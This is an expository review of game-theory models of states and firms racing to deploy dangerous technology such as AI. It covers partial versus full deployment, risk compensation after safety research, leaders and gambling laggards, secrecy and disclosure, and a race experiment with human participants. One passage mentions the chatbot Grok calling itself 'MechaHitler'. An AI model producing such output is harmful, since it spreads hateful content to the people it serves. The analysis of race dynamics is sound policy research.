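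Learning speed also affects whether the bad equilibrium exists, even when waiting is free. If the chance of learning is 25 percent instead of 1 percent, mutual partial deployment is an equilibrium only above an enmity of about 0.105. At 0.1, waiting is the only symmetric equilibrium in the tie. Because the race will soon end in mastery anyway, a state gains less by winning early to stop its rival's attempts. Faster research narrows the range of enmity in which the states need to trust each other to hold back, but it does not widen the range in which they can hold back.

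Some public proposals also describe delay. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which Roussel and colleagues quote, calls for a prohibition "until there is broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. Unlike waiting in the model, this would stop the development of superintelligence as well as its use. If a ban also stopped the research needed to make the technology safe, the conditions for lifting it would never be met.

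Economists have studied delay in settings with no shared catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites the "sleeping patent" equilibrium, in which rival firms both put off investing in a technology that may fail. Each firm delays to protect its own money, and a rival's failed investment does it no harm.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a different choice, the choice to renounce further development. Two firms develop a technology continuously, and each can stop permanently. Only further development is dangerous, so a firm that has stopped keeps earning from what it has built. Suppose that further development would raise a firm's profits by 10 percent a year if its rival stood still. If the chance of disaster is above 10 percent a year, the firm prefers to stop as long as its rival stops too.

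Firms also face a coordination problem in deciding whether to stop. Fudenberg and Koh cite the World Economic Forum of January 2026, where Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a joint pause. In one version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When the suspicion is moderate, stopping at once and racing until disaster strikes are both equilibria.

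The firms in *Racing to Ruin* can stop for good because they have an income to protect and no prospect of a safe version of the technology. The states in the central model have no such income, and a state that masters the technology can win without any danger, so they can postpone deployment but cannot give it up.

### If no level of knowledge is safe

In the variant where full deployment at level 3 still carries the risk δ0, Stafford and colleagues describe largely similar results for how the overall disaster risk varies with δ0 and with the distance between the racers. However, a simplified calculation suggests that the room for waiting shrinks considerably.

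Let r be the chance that the race ends in disaster after somebody reaches level 3, and suppose that each state otherwise still has an even chance of winning. If both wait at level 2, each now expects −r − (1 − r)e/2. Waiting survives the temptation of partial deployment if

δ1/(1 − σ1) ≥ r + (1 − r)e/2.

The left side is again the share of decisive partial attempts that end in disaster, 7.7 percent in the running example. A state with level 3 knowledge could deploy at capability 2, with a 1 percent chance of disaster and a 25 percent chance of a decisive result. If every race ended with attempts of this kind, r would be 4 percent, and the limit on enmity would fall from 0.154 to 0.077. If the states deployed fully at level 3 instead, r would be at least 11 percent, and waiting at level 2 would fail at any enmity, because the states would be waiting for a more dangerous option than the one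 they already had.

In the same variant, both states might never deploy the technology, which the original model rules out. A state at level 3 can no longer count on winning, so both might accept −q, the payoff of an endless stalemate. A state that deployed once and then returned to restraint would receive −δ − σq, where δ and σ are the values for the version it deploys. Permanent restraint is therefore an equilibrium if q is at most δ/(1 − σ) for every version. In the running example, the capability-2 version alone requires q to be at most 0.04.

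This condition does not depend on enmity, because neither side loses the race if both abandon it. Even bitter enemies could renounce the technology if each found the stalemate almost as good as victory. A state that finds the status quo hard to bear would have a high q and would still be tempted to deploy.

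## Choosing between partial and full deployment

When enmity is too high for mutual waiting to last, evenly matched rivals must choose between partial and full deployment. Full deployment wins more often and goes first against a rival that deploys partially, but in the running example it carries an 11 percent risk of disaster per attempt, compared with 1 percent for partial deployment.

### The three choices at an enmity of 0.6

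The table shows one state's expected payoff in a tie at an enmity of 0.6, if each state keeps to one choice for as long as the tie lasts. The figures for the running example are again calculated from Stafford and colleagues' payoffs.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys partially | Rival deploys fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| State waits | −0.300 | −0.592 | −0.749 |
| State deploys partially | −0.103 | −0.351 | −0.570 |
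| State deploys fully | −0.432 | −0.487 | −0.600 |

Each state does best by deploying partially, whatever the other does, so mutual partial deployment is the only equilibrium here. Both states would be better off if both waited, with a payoff of −0.300 each and no risk of disaster, but either could then improve its payoff to −0.103 by deploying partially. Mutual full deployment is the worst of the three outcomes in which both states make the same choice, and either state would gain by switching to partial deployment.

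The disadvantage of full deployment relative to partial deployment shrinks as the rival deploys more. It is 0.329 if the rival waits, 0.136 if the rival deploys partially, and only 0.030 if the rival deploys fully. A state facing a reckless rival is already likely to suffer a disaster, so its own caution protects it less, and a quick win would spare it the rival's next attempt. When enmity exceeds about 0.85, this pressure makes mutual full deployment a second equilibrium, alongside mutual partial deployment.

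If both states deploy fully, the overall risk of disaster is 43 percent, about six times the 7 percent calculated earlier for when both deploy partially. Each figure is the risk per attempt multiplied by the average number of attempts in a race. Full deployment raises the risk per attempt elevenfold, from 1 percent to 11 percent, but it also reduces the average number of attempts from about 7.2 to about 3.9, because a full attempt is almost twice as likely to end the race.

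Suppose that a state's rival deploys partially and the state switches to full deployment for a single period. The rival's chance of winning in that period falls from 11.2 to 9 percent, because the state now always goes first and its attempt is more likely to be decisive. At this level of enmity, that reduction raises the state's expected payoff by 0.013. The race is also less likely to continue, which adds another 0.037 because a continuing race lowers the state's expected payoff by about 0.35. These gains total 0.050, but the chance of disaster in the period rises by 9.9 percentage points, which lowers the expected payoff by 0.099.

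### Risk compensation

The two gains depend on how often full deployment settles the race, not on how it does so. If the technology becomes safer, they stay at 0.050 while the chance of disaster added by full deployment shrinks. Once that added chance is below five percentage points, which happens when δ0 is below about 0.061, a state whose rival deploys partially does better by deploying fully.

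Suppose safety research cuts δ0 from 0.11 to 0.05. If both states kept to partial deployment, nothing would change, since neither uses the version that became safer. But each now gains 0.011 by switching to full deployment for a period. Nearly two thirds of this gain comes from the first shot. After both have switched, neither wants to go back, because partial deployment against a fully deploying rival would give −0.503, compared with −0.437 for full deployment. The overall disaster risk rises from 7 to about 20 percent.

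This is risk compensation, in which people act more boldly because a technology has become safer. Stafford and colleagues distinguish it from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because somebody else will bear the harm. In this case each state bears the disaster in full, and both end up worse off than before the research, at −0.437 instead of −0.351. Each would prefer to undo the switch if the other did too.

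| δ0 | What the states do in equilibrium | Overall disaster risk | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | Both partial | 7% | −0.35 |
| 0.08 | Both partial, or both full | 7% or 31% | −0.35 or −0.52 |
| 0.05 | Both full | 20% | −0.44 |
| 0.03 | Both full | 12% | −0.38 |
| 0.015 | Both full | 6% | −0.34 |

Between 0.061 and 0.091, mutual partial deployment and mutual full deployment are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. The increase in danger could therefore come earlier than in the best case, as soon as each state begins to fear that the other will respond to the safer technology by deploying it fully.

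Once δ0 is below 0.061, further research reduces the overall disaster risk, but from a higher starting point. The overall risk returns to its old level only when δ0 falls below about 0.019, roughly a sixth of the original 11 percent. Merely halving δ0 from 11 percent would roughly triple the overall risk. If full deployment became almost as safe as partial deployment, with both near 1 percent, the overall risk would be about 4 percent, lower than the original 7 percent because the race would end after fewer attempts.

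Much of this depends on the model's assumption that every prevented disaster becomes a victory, so cutting δ0 from 0.11 to 0.05 also raises a full attempt's chance of winning from 14 to 20 percent. If prevented disasters became harmless failures instead, full deployment would settle the race less often and be less tempting. Both states would then keep to partial deployment until δ0 fell to about 0.03. A safety method that makes a dangerous system shut itself down should therefore tempt states toward full deployment less than one that makes the same system work as intended.

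### Proposition 1 and the leader's change of mind

Stafford and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern for states in a tie. Under their Proposition 1, there is a threshold for δ0 if δ1 is low enough and σ1, the chance that a version of capability 1 has no effect, is in an intermediate range. Below the threshold, the lowest overall disaster risk in any equilibrium rises with δ0. At the threshold, it drops to a lower level and stays there however much more dangerous full deployment becomes. In the running example, the threshold is about 0.061 and the lower level is 7.2 percent. They report that the proposition also holds with more than two racers, and when a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

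Their numerical computations suggest that the pattern extends to races that begin with a leader and a laggard. One chart sets enmity at 0.3, δ1 at 0.05, σ1 at 0.5, σ2 at 0.05 and the chance of learning at 25 percent. With these values, weak versions are riskier than in the running example, strong versions almost always settle the race, and knowledge grows much faster.

When δ0 is below about 17 percent in this chart, the only equilibrium has both states deploying fully at every stage. Between about 17 and 20 percent, there is also an equilibrium in which the laggard holds back, the leader deploys partially, and both deploy fully if the laggard catches up. Above about 20 percent, there is a still safer equilibrium in which the leader also holds back and the states deploy only partially after a tie. Recomputing the model with these values puts the overall disaster risk at about 18 percent just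 below the 17 percent threshold, 9 percent just above it, and about 4 percent past the 20 percent threshold.

With these numbers, the states have little hope of escaping the risk through research. Even if δ0 fell to 5 percent, the level of partial deployment, two states deploying fully at every stage would run an overall risk of about 5 percent, which is more than they ran when full deployment was too dangerous to use.

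At the 20 percent threshold, the leader stops deploying partially because its expectations about the future have changed, even though a partial attempt is as safe and effective as before. Stafford and colleagues explain that holding back gives the leader a better chance of mastering the technology before a disaster, but also gives the laggard more time to catch up. The leader wants to finish the race first if a tie would bring full deployment, but it can accept a tie that would bring only partial deployment.

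If nobody deploys, the laggard catches up before the leader reaches mastery in 43 percent of races. When δ0 is 20 percent, a tie in which both deploy fully is worth about −0.33 to each state, so waiting gives the leader an expected loss of 0.14. A partial attempt has a 5 percent chance of causing the disaster and a 50 percent chance of ending the race, so it is worthwhile if the expected loss from waiting exceeds 0.10. If both states would deploy only partially in a tie, the tie is worth −0.22, the expected loss from waiting falls to just under 0.10, and the leader holds back. A risk that nobody has yet taken can therefore restrain a state at an earlier stage, and research that removes the risk also removes the restraint.

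Stafford and colleagues find that overall risk peaks higher, and at a higher δ0, when enmity is 0.6 than when it is 0.3. They conclude that safety improvements are more likely to help between bitter enemies, who would deploy their most powerful versions anyway. The running example supports this conclusion with a qualification. The switch to full deployment comes at a δ0 of about 0.040 when enmity is 0.3 and about 0.082 when it is 0.9, so bitter enemies do start to benefit from further research sooner. But their risk first jumps higher, to 32 percent instead of 16, and in both cases it returns to its level before the jump only at a δ0 near 0.019.

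### When performance can vary smoothly

A state in the central model can only jump from one capability level to the next. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) present a related model in which a continuous curve shows the highest performance a competitor can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough moves the curve outward. A company that kept its performance the same would then be safer, but it can also use the improvement to raise its performance and try to outcompete its rivals.

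Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes how such competition can erase the whole benefit of a breakthrough that every company has adopted. This erosion stops at what the announcement calls the performance boundary, where companies already use the most capable systems they can reasonably build and extra performance is prohibitively expensive. At that point companies can't trade a safety improvement for more performance, so the improvement reduces the risk. Small improvements may therefore achieve nothing until they have pushed the companies to the boundary.

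An uncomfortable implication is that safety research does the most good among companies that care little about safety. They are already at the boundary, so they cannot respond by becoming bolder, whereas companies that hold back out of caution can. The full-deployment equilibrium in the central model works like the boundary, because a state that already deploys its strongest version has no bolder option.

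The two models differ on how often safety research increases risk on balance. Modeling Cooperation notes that a net increase requires a breakthrough that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins, and calls the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In the central model, a net increase occurs over a wide range of values. Part of the difference probably comes from the central model's discrete levels. When δ0 falls slightly below 0.061 in the running example, the states must jump from a 1 percent risk per attempt to 6 percent, because there is no level in between. This would describe technologies that come in large, indivisible steps, but not a system whose permissions an operator can extend one at a time. Safety research may also help researchers build more capable systems, which would push the boundary itself outward. The announcement mentions this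 effect, but its model leaves it out.

A third model reaches a similar conclusion by way of prices. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let competitors buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Cheaper computing makes both cheaper. Whether it reduces the risk depends on the "safety tax", the extra cost of making a system safe, and on how quickly this cost grows with performance. Each competitor's safety, measured as its odds of not causing a disaster, is proportional to

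X_s^α × p^(−θ), where p is proportional to X_p^β.

Here X_s and X_p are the computing power used for safety and for performance, p is performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Doubling both X_s and X_p multiplies a competitor's odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the odds fall by about 16 percent. When competitors are identical, cheaper computing therefore raises the risk if θ exceeds α/β and lowers it if θ is smaller.

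Jensen and colleagues also consider a subsidy for only one competitor. A small subsidy can raise the risk by intensifying the contest, but a large enough one brings the risk close to zero, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured competitor can focus on safety. They found these patterns by solving the model at many chosen values and did not prove that they always hold. Performance in their model comes from investment. They distinguish this from a choice about how to use the technology, such as whether a car may drive itself only on highways or also on city streets. Choices about use are closer to partial deployment, and Jensen and colleagues expect a safety tax there too.

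The direction of the effect can also depend on the number of rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities. Giving every firm more resources always makes the expected arrival of AGI earlier, but the effect on risk reverses at a critical number of firms. Beyond that number, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

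In some races, more safety research would still leave most of the danger in place. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, the baseline race has a 75 percent chance of causing the catastrophe. Requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research, instead of a twentieth, lowers the chance to 53.6 percent. If the laboratories coordinated on a slower pace, it would be 4.1 percent.

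### Evidence from real technologies

Nobody has observed risk compensation with a technology that could ruin every competitor, and the evidence from ordinary accidents is mixed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Some later studies of motorists found little or no such effect. The evidence for risk compensation is stronger in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, which Sobel and Nesbit studied in 2007 and Pope and Tollison in 2010.

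The performance boundary helps explain the contrast. A racing driver has good reason to trade extra safety for speed, because going slightly faster noticeably improves the chance of winning, whereas a commuter would save only a minute or two. Similarly, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races between states for a dangerous military technology are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory.

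Aviation shows why the direction can change over time. If aeroplanes had remained as dangerous as the first prototypes, hardly anybody would have flown, and few people would have died in crashes. Early safety improvements made mass air travel possible, which led to more deaths. Later improvements reduced the danger to passengers, since airlines gain little by flying recklessly.

The evidence on military AI is mostly a forecast. Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the major powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons, partly because a weapon without a human in control might kill civilians or escalate a crisis. Some experts and officials expected these weapons to eventually make fewer errors than people. Stafford and colleagues worry about the period before then, when the weapons are safe enough for a government to accept but could still start a war.

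A more familiar candidate from commercial AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. RLHF makes models more reliable, and may therefore have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. It is hard to say how much of the safety gain those releases offset without knowing what the companies would have released without RLHF. Measuring this is even harder because a safety method can work immediately, while the riskier deployment it encourages can come years later.

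### Whether safety research can backfire

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that some AI safety research does harm. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and governments can understand it, and illegible if they overlook it. Leaders and governments are unlikely to deploy a system while legible problems remain open, so solving those problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Dai would therefore rather have researchers make illegible problems legible.

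In the central model, states know δ0 exactly. Suppose instead that δ0 is 0.11 in the running example, but the states notice only 0.08 of it and are deploying partially. Research then removes half of the danger they can see. They now believe that δ0 is 0.04 and deploy fully, but it is really 0.07, and the overall disaster risk is 27 percent. If they had known the true value, mutual partial deployment would have remained an equilibrium. Research that reveals a danger can therefore restore caution without making the technology safer. However, mutual full deployment would also be an equilibrium at 0.07, so the states would still have to trust each other.

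One commenter below the post replies that "good things are good", so if a real improvement provokes a bad response, people should work on the response rather than give up the improvement. Dai answers that people who make AI more capable could defend their work the same way, since they also leave it to others to deploy the results safely. The commenter is right that the people who respond badly do the damage, but a researcher who can foresee that response still has to take it into account.

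Another commenter doubts that leaders would stop for unsolved problems at all, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". If the commenter is right, this is the most damaging objection to Dai's argument, because safety research cannot remove leaders' restraint if they have none. In the central model, too, reducing δ0 always helps when the states would deploy fully anyway. Whether safety research backfires therefore depends on how much decision-makers are holding back because of the danger that the research addresses.

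Dai also describes a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF. Christiano argues that researchers may have to solve a visible problem, such as making present models behave, before they know enough to solve a more obscure one, such as controlling models much more capable than people. Dai disputes how promising that route is, and asks whether there are even more obscure problems that would be safer to work on.

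*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a 2026 forum post, describes how safety research could backfire without making anybody bolder. ("P doom" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Cautious laboratories adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and take the lead. The argument depends on safeguards slowing laboratories down, and its author thinks this may be its weakest premise. If uneven adoption is the problem, a government should make the safeguards compulsory. Risk compensation would suggest the opposite remedy, because in the central model both states have the safer technology and use it to take more risk.

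Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could keep working, but that it may sometimes be better to withhold results until they have made powerful versions much safer. Rivals would then skip the stage at which the technology is just safe enough to tempt them. Alternatively, researchers could work on a less powerful version and give states a better substitute for the dangerous one. In the running example, with δ0 at 0.05, δ1 would have to fall from 1 percent to below about 0.3 percent before mutual partial deployment became an equilibrium again. Full deployment would also remain an equilibrium, but if the states managed to leave it, the overall risk would be about 2 percent.

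Withholding results until they are good enough requires knowing how good they are. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe. A researcher with a promising method cannot yet tell whether it would halve the danger of full deployment or cut it tenfold. In the running example, halving the danger would be worse than no improvement.

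## Leaders, laggards and close races

A laggard at level 1 has no partial version, so it can deploy only the version it understands least. In the running example, deploying that version gives the laggard an 11 percent chance of causing the disaster and only a 2 percent chance of winning.

### When the laggard gambles

A laggard would make such a poor bet only if it expected to lose anyway and thought losing almost as bad as the disaster. Suppose it is certain to lose if it holds back, which is worth −e. A single attempt causes the disaster with probability δ0, changes nothing with probability σ1, and otherwise wins. Its expected payoff is

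−δ0 − σ1 × e,

which is better than −e if

e(1 − σ1) > δ0.

In the running example, 11 of every 13 decisive attempts by a laggard end in disaster, so it gambles only if enmity exceeds about 0.85. The full model puts this limit slightly higher, at about 0.86, because a laggard that holds back still has a 3 percent chance of catching up and winning. Tied states give up mutual waiting at an enmity of only 0.154. They have less to fear from waiting than a laggard does, but they also have much better odds if they gamble.

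Whether the laggard gambles depends as much on the quality of the weak version as on enmity. Stafford and colleagues call 1 − σ1 "low-tech performance", and it is 13 percent in the running example. If it were 15 percent, the most the model allows, the laggard would gamble when enmity exceeded about 0.74. If it were close to 11 percent, nearly every decisive attempt would be a disaster and the laggard would never gamble. Higher enmity can make up for lower low-tech performance, and vice versa, but only within limits.

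Faster learning also encourages the laggard to hold back. If each state had a 25 percent chance of learning per period instead of 1 percent, a laggard that held back would win about 15 percent of the time, so in the running example it would hold back at any level of enmity.

Once the laggard starts to gamble, most of the harm falls on the leader. At an enmity of 0.9, gambling raises the laggard's chance of winning the race from 3 to 9 percent and its expected payoff by only 0.016. It lowers the leader's expected payoff by 0.42 and raises the overall disaster risk from 7 to 44 percent.

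### Three cases

Proposition 2 of Stafford and colleagues compares the overall disaster risk of a race that starts with a gap (a leader at level 2 and a laggard at level 1) with that of a race that starts with a tie at level 2. As before, they take the equilibrium with the lowest risk. The answer depends on e(1 − σ1), the product of enmity and low-tech performance, and on a threshold τ:

- If e(1 − σ1) is at most 2δ1, neither race carries any risk.
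- If it is above 2δ1 but no higher than τ, the tie is riskier.
- If it is above τ, the gap is riskier.

The threshold lies between 2δ1 and 1 − σ2 − δ0 + δ1, the upper limit the model's restrictions place on low-tech performance. In the running example these bounds are 0.02 and 0.15, and the laggard begins to gamble when the product reaches about 0.11. The table, again calculated from the model's payoffs, shows what each state does below and above that point.

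| Enmity | Leader | Laggard | Both, if tied | Risk from a gap | Risk from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.154 | Waits | Waits | Wait | 0 | 0 |
| 0.154 to 0.177 | Waits | Waits | Partial | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.177 to 0.86 | Partial | Waits | Partial | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Above 0.86 | Partial | Full | Partial | 44% | 7.2% |

In the third row, a tie is riskier than a gap by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, because the leader's partial attempts are as dangerous as those of two tied states. The difference is larger when the leader is willing to wait. In the earlier chart, with an enmity of 0.3 and faster learning, the risk once full deployment is dangerous enough is about 4 percent with a gap and about 9 percent with a tie.

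The proof requires the conditions given earlier for the case without risk: a low δ1, an intermediate δ0, and learning that is slow enough or fast enough. The danger of full deployment must be intermediate, low enough that a sufficiently bitter and capable laggard will accept it but high enough that the same states would choose partial deployment once they were level.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If partial deployment is dangerous enough, tied states do not deploy at all, so a tie is safe and the only risk comes from a laggard that gambles. If partial and full deployment are both fairly safe, states deploy fully at every stage, but a tie can still be safer because when a laggard catches up, somebody is more likely to win or master the technology before a disaster happens.

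The proposition contradicts the common intuition that rivals cut the most corners when they are evenly matched. Laggards are dangerous only when they are close enough to have a chance of winning and hostile enough to the leader to want to take it. A laggard too far behind to win even by cutting corners has no reason to cut them, and Stafford and colleagues find that overall risk is often lowest in that case. They would not expect Britain to trade safety for speed to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might.

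### Why the leader may deploy sooner

A gambling laggard also gives the leader more reason to deploy early, since a win would prevent the laggard's later attempts.

To separate this motive from the leader's own wish to win, suppose a leader with an enmity of only 0.1, which would normally wait, faces a much more hostile laggard that deploys in every period. This departs from the central model, which gives both states the same enmity. If the leader waits for mastery, the laggard's repeated attempts lead to disaster in 75 percent of races. If the leader deploys partially instead, the overall risk falls to 44 percent, even though both states now make dangerous attempts. The leader's expected payoff improves from −0.77 to −0.45, almost entirely because disaster is less likely.

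When both states have an enmity of 0.9, the leader would deploy partially whatever the laggard does. By making an attempt instead of waiting one period, the leader gains just 0.003 if the laggard holds back and 0.057 if the laggard gambles.

The laggard's gamble can also push the leader towards full deployment. When the leader deploys partially, both states use versions of capability 1, and a coin toss decides who goes first. Full deployment guarantees the leader the first shot. In the running example, this guarantee reduces the disadvantage of full deployment from 0.088 to 0.024, which is not enough to justify the extra danger. Stafford and colleagues find that the leader does deploy fully with some other values. They compare the leader to a government considering a preventive attack because it expects something worse later.

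The leader might prefer to lose its lead. At an enmity of 0.9, it expects −0.514 when it faces a gambling laggard and −0.490 in a tie, where both would deploy partially. Sharing its knowledge with the laggard would therefore benefit both. This holds for enmities between about 0.86 and 0.96. Above that, the leader minds losing so much that it would rather keep its lead and run the risk. The model doesn't let the leader share its knowledge, and a real government would have to be very sure that its rival would become more careful before sharing.

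Other countries could in principle help the laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues raise both possibilities but suggest that reducing enmity may work better, since that never increases the risk in their model. Their caution seems right, because a country that misjudged the laggard's hostility or its weapon could turn a harmless laggard into a dangerous one. They see the same problem if spying made secrets impossible to keep. Bitter rivals that were already close would draw level and become more careful, but laggards that had been hopelessly behind would become able to compete, and a state with a temporary lead would want to use it before losing it.

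### Private disasters and a third racer

In many races, a failure mostly harms whoever caused it. Stafford and colleagues give the example of the American military's rapid adoption of new aircraft during the Second World War, when flying accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. In the variant where a disaster harms only the state that deployed, the leader has no reason to deploy early to stop the laggard. Proposition 2 still holds, because a laggard gambles when it is about to lose, even if it alone would suffer the disaster.

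With three states, the risk also depends on how many are in the lead. One leader with two laggards is the safest arrangement when enmity or low-tech performance is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either. A laggard weighs its choices differently when it faces two leaders instead of one, so the race may become more or less dangerous when only one laggard catches up.

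In Stafford and colleagues' variant where even level 3 is unsafe, a state can be one or two levels behind. A two-level gap is more dangerous than a one-level gap or a tie when enmity and low-tech performance are both high, but it is the safest of the three when either is low.

### What rivals know about each other

All of this assumes that each state can tell whether it is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption in a simpler model, where two states compete once and the winner always deploys. Neither state can wait, so restraint means building a safer version of the technology.

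Each state has a capability x, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which reduces its performance to x − s. The winner deploys successfully with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states. The payoffs are equivalent to those of the central model, with the same measure of enmity.

A state that leads by d in performance wins with probability

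1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when m is 5 and an 88 percent chance when m is 20. They expect low decisiveness when researchers must search among many ideas for one that works, and high decisiveness when a new technology is a further step along a known path. In a more decisive race, each bit of safety given up buys a larger chance of winning, which explains why such races are usually more dangerous.

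*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the work, gives the formulas for the extreme case in which the better performer always wins. If capabilities are public, a leader whose capability exceeds its rival's by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is ahead by 0.09 chooses a safety level of 0.1 and so causes a disaster 90 percent of the time. A leader that is ahead by 0.9 or more chooses to be perfectly safe.

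Whether disclosing rivals' capabilities makes a race safer depends on decisiveness. When decisiveness is low, rivals who know they are far apart become much more careful, and only close rivals go on cutting corners. If each knows only its own capability, neither can be sure they are far apart, so both remain less careful. When decisiveness is high, close rivals cut safety so much that this outweighs the caution of distant ones, and disclosure does more harm than good.

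In an example that Emery and colleagues calculate with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, disclosure increases the risk only if m exceeds about 6. At that value, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. Even above it, disclosure may add little risk. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, their formulas imply a disaster risk of about 49 percent whether capabilities are public or private.

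The risk is lower, at 20 percent, if the states do not know even their own capabilities. Emery and colleagues prove that this ignorance is never more dangerous than either alternative. Without this knowledge, a weak state has no special reason to cut corners, and no state can respond to a close race. It is hard to see how a government could use this result, since a government running a serious research programme would learn something about its own progress.

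Advice about secrecy depends on how progress happens. If AI advances mainly through larger versions of known systems, so that a small lead is likely to decide the race, Emery and colleagues think laboratories might reduce the risk by obscuring their performance. If progress depends on ideas nobody has had yet, openness is safer. However, their model takes disclosure as given and leaves out rivals who hide a capability and then surprise others with it.

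Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein on the Manhattan Project. He said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one. Reliable information would have shown that the two sides were far apart in the race, and the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues favours disclosure in that situation.

### Why the models disagree about close races

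In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, close races are the most dangerous when information is public, while in the central model a tie can be the safest position. This is partly because the models differ in what a state can do with its knowledge. In the central model, tied states at level 2 have a partial version that is far safer than anything a laggard can build, and if full deployment is risky enough, they will not try to outdo each other by deploying fully. In the Emery-Xu model, either state can always gain a little by giving up a little safety.

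The models also differ in whose recklessness matters. In the central model, the laggard gets a turn whenever the leader's attempt comes to nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues initially assume that only the winner can deploy, so a reckless laggard does no harm unless it wins.

They then relax this assumption by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and loser's choices, so a losing state can still do damage. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight rises toward one half, because losers tend to be less capable and to have cut more corners, and because each state benefits less from its own caution when part of the outcome depends on the other's. In the example where nobody knows any state's capability and the better performer always wins, giving the loser equal weight raises the risk from 20 to 56 percent.

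### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online for a race experiment with small but real stakes, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

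The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid between 0.6 and 2.4 units, and Unsafe always paid more. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Tied players each faced the same lottery.

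The loser of the race faced no setback, however recklessly either player had behaved. The experiment can therefore test whether people gamble when they fall behind, but not how they act when a gamble could ruin both sides. It also removes one reason for the leader to hurry, which is to prevent a disaster caused by the rival.

Fernández Domingos and Han calculate what rational players would do if each had to choose Safe or Unsafe for the whole race. Two Safe players each expect 50 units from the prize and 9 from the rounds, a total of 59. If one of them switches to Unsafe, that player is certain to win the race and expects (1 − p) × 121.6, where p is the maximum risk. Safe is therefore the better reply to Safe if p is at least 0.515. Two Unsafe players each expect (1 − p) × 68. If one of them switches to Safe, that player loses the race and gets 5.4, so Unsafe is the better reply to Unsafe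 if p is at most 0.921.

The race is a coordination game between 0.515 and 0.921. The 60 and 90 percent conditions both fall in this range, so it is less surprising that participants behaved similarly in both, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference before collecting the data.

The thresholds apply only to this simplified choice. When players can respond to each other, always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, copy the other player's Safe moves from then on, and win by half a step with little risk. At 90 percent risk, the only equilibrium among the four strategies considered is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. Against an Unsafe opponent, this keeps a player half a step behind, which is an advantage when only winners can suffer the setback. If everyone suffered the catastrophe, losing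 the race would not protect a player.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. They chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent. The drop is small to moderate, about a third of a standard deviation, but it is not robust. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent condition later, and 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the others. The differences between conditions are not statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

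The clearest result is that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round. The regression implies that a participant with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after both players chose Safe would have had about a 65 percent chance if the opponent had chosen Unsafe instead.

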